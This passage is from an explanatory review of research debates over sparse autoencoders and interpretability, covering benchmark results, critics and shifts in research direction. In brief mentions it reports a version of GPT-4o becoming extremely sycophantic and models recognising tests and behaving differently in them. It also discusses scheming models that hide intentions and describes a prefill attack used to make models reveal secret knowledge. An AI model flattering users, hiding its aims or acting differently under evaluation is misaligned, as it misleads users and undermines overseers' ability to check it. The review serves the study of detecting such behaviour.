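Smith and colleagues had cited Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, but these SAEs recovered no more features than BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. Because the features in that test were independent, absorption could not occur, so the test could not show whether Matryoshka SAEs prevent it.

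The researchers also tried the four designs on the more realistic artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, in which features are correlated. They measured how similar each true feature was to its closest latent. With 100 active latents, the average similarity was 0.825 for TopK, 0.499 for JumpReLU, 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.375 for Matryoshka. They reused the training settings from their first test, which may not have suited every design. Still, a design that reduces absorption can evidently be worse at finding features overall.

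A different repair deals with latents that fire too often. Smith and colleagues noticed that some SAEs have latents that are active on a large share of tokens but don't mean much. These latents are easy to miss in the usual interpretability score, which counts every latent equally, so they explored weighting the score by how often each latent fires. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.2% of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on 20% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.70, which better describes what a researcher will see when looking at a typical token.

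Training can also discourage latents that fire often. An ordinary penalty on the number of active latents is the same for one latent that fires on 20% of tokens as for a hundred that each fire on 0.2%. A penalty that grows with the square of the frequency is a hundred times as large for the single latent as for the hundred combined. Bushnaq and colleagues used a similar idea when they penalised parts of the weights that do several unrelated jobs. Squaring the frequency should make the active latents easier to interpret, but not necessarily more useful.

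Other proposed methods would learn the relations between concepts as well as the concepts themselves. Chanin and colleagues suggest extending meta-SAEs or using forms of sparsity that treat related latents as a group. They also suggest accepting absorption and using it to find which concepts imply others, since an absorbed latent's encoder and decoder point in noticeably different directions. The group that published *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had itself proposed OrtSAE in 2025, a design meant to find features that can't be divided further.

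So far, better scores have seldom led to better results on tasks. Newer designs, for example, brought little improvement on the 113 datasets. In the experiments with random parts, fixing the decoder at random values cut the explained variance from 0.852 to 0.570 but reduced single-latent accuracy only from 0.721 to 0.692. If reconstruction can fall that far with so little effect on accuracy, a small improvement in it is unlikely to help much, which may be why the newer designs gained so little.

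### What would decide the question

More data and longer training can't fix absorption in sparse autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, because even in the simplest case the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the true one. A different loss can fix it in theory, but might introduce other faults. Researchers could check this on artificial data that contains both implied concepts and rare ones, where they can compute the loss of the true dictionary and compare it with that of the learned one. Finding a design that gives the true dictionary the lower loss, and that learns it from many random starts, would be strong evidence that the faults can be fixed. If each new loss removed one kind of wrong dictionary but led to another, that would suggest a limit to what sparsity alone can recover.

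Researchers can run a similar test on real models by training SAEs from different random seeds. If longer training lowers the loss and makes the SAEs agree, including on rare latents, the disagreement came from unfinished training. If the SAEs reach the same low loss with different latents, the loss doesn't determine a single set of latents, and more training won't change that. Researchers would then have to add some other requirement or treat groups of latents as the units.

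A repaired SAE should also beat the partly random ones by a clear margin on every test, and then compare better with linear probes on unfamiliar data than today's SAEs do. The most damaging result for SAEs would be successful repairs that didn't improve performance on the tasks. If general latents fired whenever they should, and independent runs produced the same latents, but sparse probes still missed harmful requests that a linear probe caught, better dictionaries would no longer be a plausible remedy. It would be more likely that concepts like harmfulness are not short combinations of simpler ones.

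## Whether losing to simple baselines should redirect research

Researchers have to decide how much effort to put into SAEs without knowing whether they can be repaired. Google DeepMind's team concluded that the field was putting too much work into them. It reasoned that SAEs had lost to simpler methods on fair tasks, and that a method which will matter for future models should already be useful for something. Critics have attacked both the reasons and the conclusion. Some think the team cut back too far, and others think it should have cut back years earlier.

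### Whether the tasks were fair

A commenter on the March post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues objected that their test started from a human concept and checked whether the SAE had learned it. The SAE might have learned a slightly different concept, one that has a 0.98 correlation with the dataset's definition of harmful intent, and this might be the concept the model uses. A linear probe learns the dataset's definition from the labels, so it would score higher on this test even if researchers could learn more about the model from the SAE. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

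That would better test whether latents match the model's concepts, but the probe would keep its advantage, because researchers can train it on prompts labeled by whether the model refused. Smith and colleagues also counted the result against SAEs regardless of its cause, since people want to detect harmful intent even if the model uses a different concept.

Sam Marks of Anthropic made a different objection in the same discussion. He thought only about 35% of interpretability's expected value came from discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He saw most of the value in cases where no dataset can separate the reasoning people want from the reasoning they don't. For example, a model might answer a question by working out the truth or by working out what the questioner believes. Both give the same answer whenever the questioner is right, so answers that people have marked as correct can't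 teach a probe to tell them apart.

Marks and his colleagues had worked on a simpler case of this kind, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. They used SAE latents to remove the influence of gender without labelled data that isolated gender. Marks conceded that a simple method based on deleting tokens also works well here, which made him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder cases. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could instead collect better data.

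The main tests of early 2025 did not cover Marks's kind of problem, where good labels are impossible to get. Kantamneni and colleagues came closest when they tried to prune irrelevant latents, which helped only a little. So the tests were fair for the uses they examined, but they don't show whether SAEs help when good labels are unavailable.

### Whether a method should already be useful

Marks agreed with DeepMind that a promising method should show some use early. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He had treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, so the negative results changed his view less. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's internals had much more to reconsider.

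Others doubt that early usefulness is a reliable guide. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 discussion that included Ryan Greenblatt and Neel Nanda, one participant said in an opening statement that the field was far from useful, but that a method can start out that way and become useful as it slowly grows more powerful. Christopher Potts of Stanford University gave examples of such reversals in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and number theory seemed to have no practical use until modern encryption.

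These examples show that early dismissal can be wrong, but not how often. Potts lists fields that succeeded, and an estimate would also need the dismissed fields that failed. He credits interpretability with several improvements to models but says he has no success story to point to in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals to find or fix the problem. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such testing stops working.

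The success of a simple method may not last either. A Google DeepMind post reports that the best way to make a model reveal secret knowledge was a prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. A commenter expected this to work less well as models become smarter and learn to look out for it, and suggested testing it now on models deliberately made aware of the trick. One of the post's authors agreed that this could answer a narrow question, but preferred to study a real model when one already has the problem.

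Researchers therefore need to repeat baseline comparisons as models change. Each comparison still gives some information about the future, because a method that does worse than a probe today can overtake it only if the method improves or the probe gets worse.

### Planning by impact or following curiosity

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, made the most discussed objection to DeepMind's December post. He argued that choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from curiosity and a desire to find deep truths. He thought almost nobody could say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs would help. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years.

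Ngo later distinguished between work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians, engineering to make models better aligned, and the search for scientific principles. He wanted more of the science, because it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and because researchers would know in advance that a solution would work. He thought pragmatic interpretability aimed at engineering but might drift towards persuasion. For example, research on stopping models from behaving differently in tests could become a way to get better evidence for politicians and company leaders. He added that the harshest part of his comment was about other areas of AI safety.

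Rohin Shah, who had co-written the March post, replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements. He thought that methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought could be what prevents a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. He pointed out that Ngo's advice also depends on being unsure whether most engineering work on safety does more good than harm, while Shah expects that work to reduce risk substantially overall. Someone who shares Shah's view can accept everything Ngo says about Newton and still choose DeepMind's programme.

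The DeepMind team had anticipated part of the objection. It wrote that undirected research might well produce the largest breakthroughs, and that its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But it expected that the field already did too much, because many researchers enjoy this kind of work most. It also said that researchers who reached its two-week limit could check for progress and then decide to continue. The team thought it was harder to identify great ideas than to persevere with them.

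David Bau of Northeastern University answered the DeepMind post at a workshop in December 2025, in remarks published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He wants interpretability researchers to ask what it means to think, even without a practical reason, and he uses Galileo as his example. Around 1600, Venetian craftsmen were making spectacles, which were practical and very valuable. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope that magnified twenty times, and with it he let the Venetian Senate see ships fifty miles away. He then pointed it at the sky, for which there was no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

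A reader objected that Galileo was not merely curious, since he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The story also partly supports DeepMind's position, because Galileo's telescope had proved far better than the naked eye at spotting ships before he used it to study Jupiter. SAEs had achieved no comparable success when researchers began using them to look for a model's true features. Bau's point about the choice of questions still stands, because a team that studied only the Senate's problems would have had no reason to study the sky.

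### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI gave his personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely. His first reason is that some questions, such as whether a model is scheming, are hard to answer from its behaviour alone. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger instead shows the program's state directly, so a programmer can suddenly notice many wrong assumptions.

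Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and he thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. If someone fixes a program by changing settings until it runs, they can't tell how long the fix will last.

DeepMind's team found that simple methods that don't examine a model's internals often worked, and it no longer believed that studying the internals is automatically more rigorous. In its shutdown study, changing the instructions was enough to distinguish between the explanations the team was considering. This doesn't answer Gao's argument for a model that hides its intentions well, but nobody has yet shown that a complete mechanistic account would expose such a model.

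The two sides disagree less about measurement than their papers' titles suggest. Gao agrees that a field needs regular tests of its progress, but says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he knows. Researchers therefore use weaker ones. They have less incentive to use stricter tests, because a paper that passes one may report a result that looks no more impressive than earlier results. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

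As evidence of progress, he compares circuits for behaviours of similar complexity. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, while his group's recent circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the newer circuits come from models trained to be sparse. Part of the gain therefore comes from studying models that are easier to interpret.

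These are internal measures, like the reconstruction scores that DeepMind regretted using. But DeepMind also accepts a correct prediction as a proxy task if the prediction could have been wrong and understanding the behaviour matters for safety. Gao's group met the first condition when it predicted that its model would close too few brackets in very long lists.

A commenter asked Gao what full understanding would mean, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious instead of pragmatic if it is only to answer particular questions more reliably. But the commenter liked most of the research Gao recommended, so the two disagreed more about the goal than about what to do next.

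### The worry about two scoreboards

A blogger named Yogesh criticised DeepMind's programme on different grounds in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026). He describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much a method improves a chosen outcome, such as by reducing deception. A project can do well on one and badly on the other. He thinks researchers who try to track both will end up tracking only the second, because progress on it is easier to see.

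He also considers the competition uneven, because interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but have to beat methods that skip it. The projects that survive will be the ones that win these comparisons, even if others would have taught people more. He advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving results.

His main example is Anthropic's NLAs, which turn activations into English. Nobody can tell which part of an activation produced which part of the description, so he thinks NLAs explain little. They may also be unsafe as monitors because they can describe thoughts that aren't there. These weaknesses are real, but NLAs have done better than his account suggests. They helped Anthropic find the faulty training examples that made Claude answer in Russian and helped automated investigators uncover a hidden objective.

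The complaint about cost applies more to SAEs than to interpretability in general, since Google's probes for detecting cyberattacks cost far less than querying a language model. DeepMind's post also includes tasks on the first scoreboard, such as the auditing game. Yogesh is right that such tasks are harder to build than a benchmark for a detector, so a busy team may choose to work on the detector instead.

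### The view that the failure was foreseeable

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks DeepMind changed course too late. In a comment on the December post, he said he had been sceptical for years and had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, though he thanked Nanda for changing course in public when most people do so quietly.

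Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had made the full argument in May 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. A leading model takes up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, or about a kilobyte. Compressing by a factor of about a billion has to leave out the unusual cases in which simple rules fail, and those are often the cases in which the risks arise.

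Hendrycks and Hiscott also give examples from the field's history. In one, a 2020 paper tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. The maps hardly changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, so they could not have shown much of what the model had learned. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months studying a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent" and want fewer resources to go to this research, though they don't ask everyone to stop.

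DeepMind now accepts part of this. Its team thinks networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that researchers have barely begun to explain. The team is willing to ignore the tail or limit its effects. Hendrycks and Hiscott would answer that the danger lies in the tail. But the same objection applies to any method that summarises a model, including their own proposal, representation engineering, which reads and edits patterns of activity across many neurons.

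Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he has a stake in the comparison, but the 2025 results do favour such methods. For example, difference-in-means directions beat SAE latents at steering. The results are less informative about mechanisms because an SAE latent, like a difference-in-means direction, describes a pattern across many neurons and doesn't explain how a model computes anything. DeepMind's team doubts that SAE research counts as reverse-engineering.

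The team thanked Shah for having been right about many of these points well before the team was, and named Greenblatt and several other early critics. But the sceptical statement in the 2023 discussion also included the caveats that it was hard to be confident a new field would fail and that the first SAE results were encouraging. DeepMind's researchers predicted that sparse SAE probes would generalise better, and nobody could be sure this was wrong until someone tested it.

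### Whether the field was over-invested

Smith and colleagues offered this only as speculation, and it is the hardest claim to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says that tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability, but that figure covers more than SAEs and doesn't show whether the amount was too large. In December, DeepMind's team found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

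The claim is about the value of adding researchers, which can be low even when the goal is worth pursuing. As a made-up example, suppose 20 people working on SAEs have a 5% chance of a breakthrough and 100 people have a 6% chance. Moving 80 of the 100 to other work would lower the chance by only one percentage point. Someone could accept this and still agree with Gao that a few people should make the big bet. DeepMind likewise asked for more pragmatic work at the margin but wanted some ambitious work to continue.

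The evidence for misdirected effort within SAE research is stronger. Before 2025, researchers kept publishing new SAE designs, which barely improved results on the 113 datasets. Few people compared SAEs with good baselines, although doing so takes far fewer resources than training a new collection of SAEs.

### How far research moved

DeepMind's team did change direction, and says that the negative results were a reason. Other changes that look like consequences had already begun.

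| Change | Date | Connection with the negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers propose transcoders | 2023 and 2024 | Began earlier |
| Daniel Tan leaves mechanistic interpretability | December 2024 | Came before most of them |
| Apollo's group publishes its first method for decomposing weights | January 2025 | Began earlier |
| DeepMind makes SAE research a lower priority | March 2025 | Direct, by its own account |
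| DeepMind adopts its pragmatic programme | December 2025 | One cause among several |

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), Tan wrote that he cared more about high-level questions, such as what a model's goals are, than about how it stores a particular fact. He later said he also had a general sense that ambitious interpretability wasn't working out. DeepMind gave rapid progress in AI as another reason for its December programme, since newer models had begun to show behaviour, such as recognising tests, that researchers could previously only speculate about.

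Interest continued elsewhere. In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In December, DeepMind still described using SAEs to look for scheming as not very neglected. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* still described much excitement about SAEs, alongside a growing number of negative results.

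These examples cover only particular people and groups, so they don't show how many researchers switched. Conference programmes would show a shift only after a delay, because papers presented in mid-2025 mostly describe work begun before March. The evidence better fits a field that spread out over several methods than one that abandoned SAEs.

### Why the comparisons came so late

About fifteen months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and AxBench, the first large comparison of SAEs with prompting and fine-tuning. The simple methods already existed. A commenter on the March post recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes classify well but give poor directions for steering, while subtracting the average activations of two classes works well for both classification and steering. The commenter's group published this only as one figure in a longer paper on representation engineering, and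 didn't test SAEs, which researchers were just starting to use. AxBench later found the same difference between probes and subtracted averages.

Early successes made comparing SAEs with simple baselines seem less urgent. When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed earlier work in February 2025, they found surprisingly few negative results. The promising studies had each examined a single example in detail, with baselines of varying quality. Such a study can show that SAEs work in a particular case, but researchers who look for a suitable example will usually find one.

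Reconstruction error was also convenient. A researcher can compute it for any SAE without labels and immediately see whether a new design does better, whereas a practical task requires data, baselines and some idea of what counts as success. Practical tasks can mislead researchers too, so DeepMind's team tells them to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at a task without serving the real goal.

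Much of the negative evidence came from people who had built SAEs or wanted them to succeed. This makes it more credible in one respect, since they knew how to train SAEs well and had good reason to try. Smith and colleagues, for example, retrained their SAEs on chat data before accepting the negative result. But because the key studies shared some researchers and SAEs, a replication by outsiders would add more evidence than another study from the same groups.

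The March post collected results that the DeepMind team had not considered suitable for a paper. Informal publication let other researchers see the failures, and the doubts about what caused them, soon after the team found them. Tests that SAEs failed can also be reused. SAEBench made the unlearning experiment by Farrell and colleagues one of its standard tests, so anyone with a new SAE design can check whether it does better.
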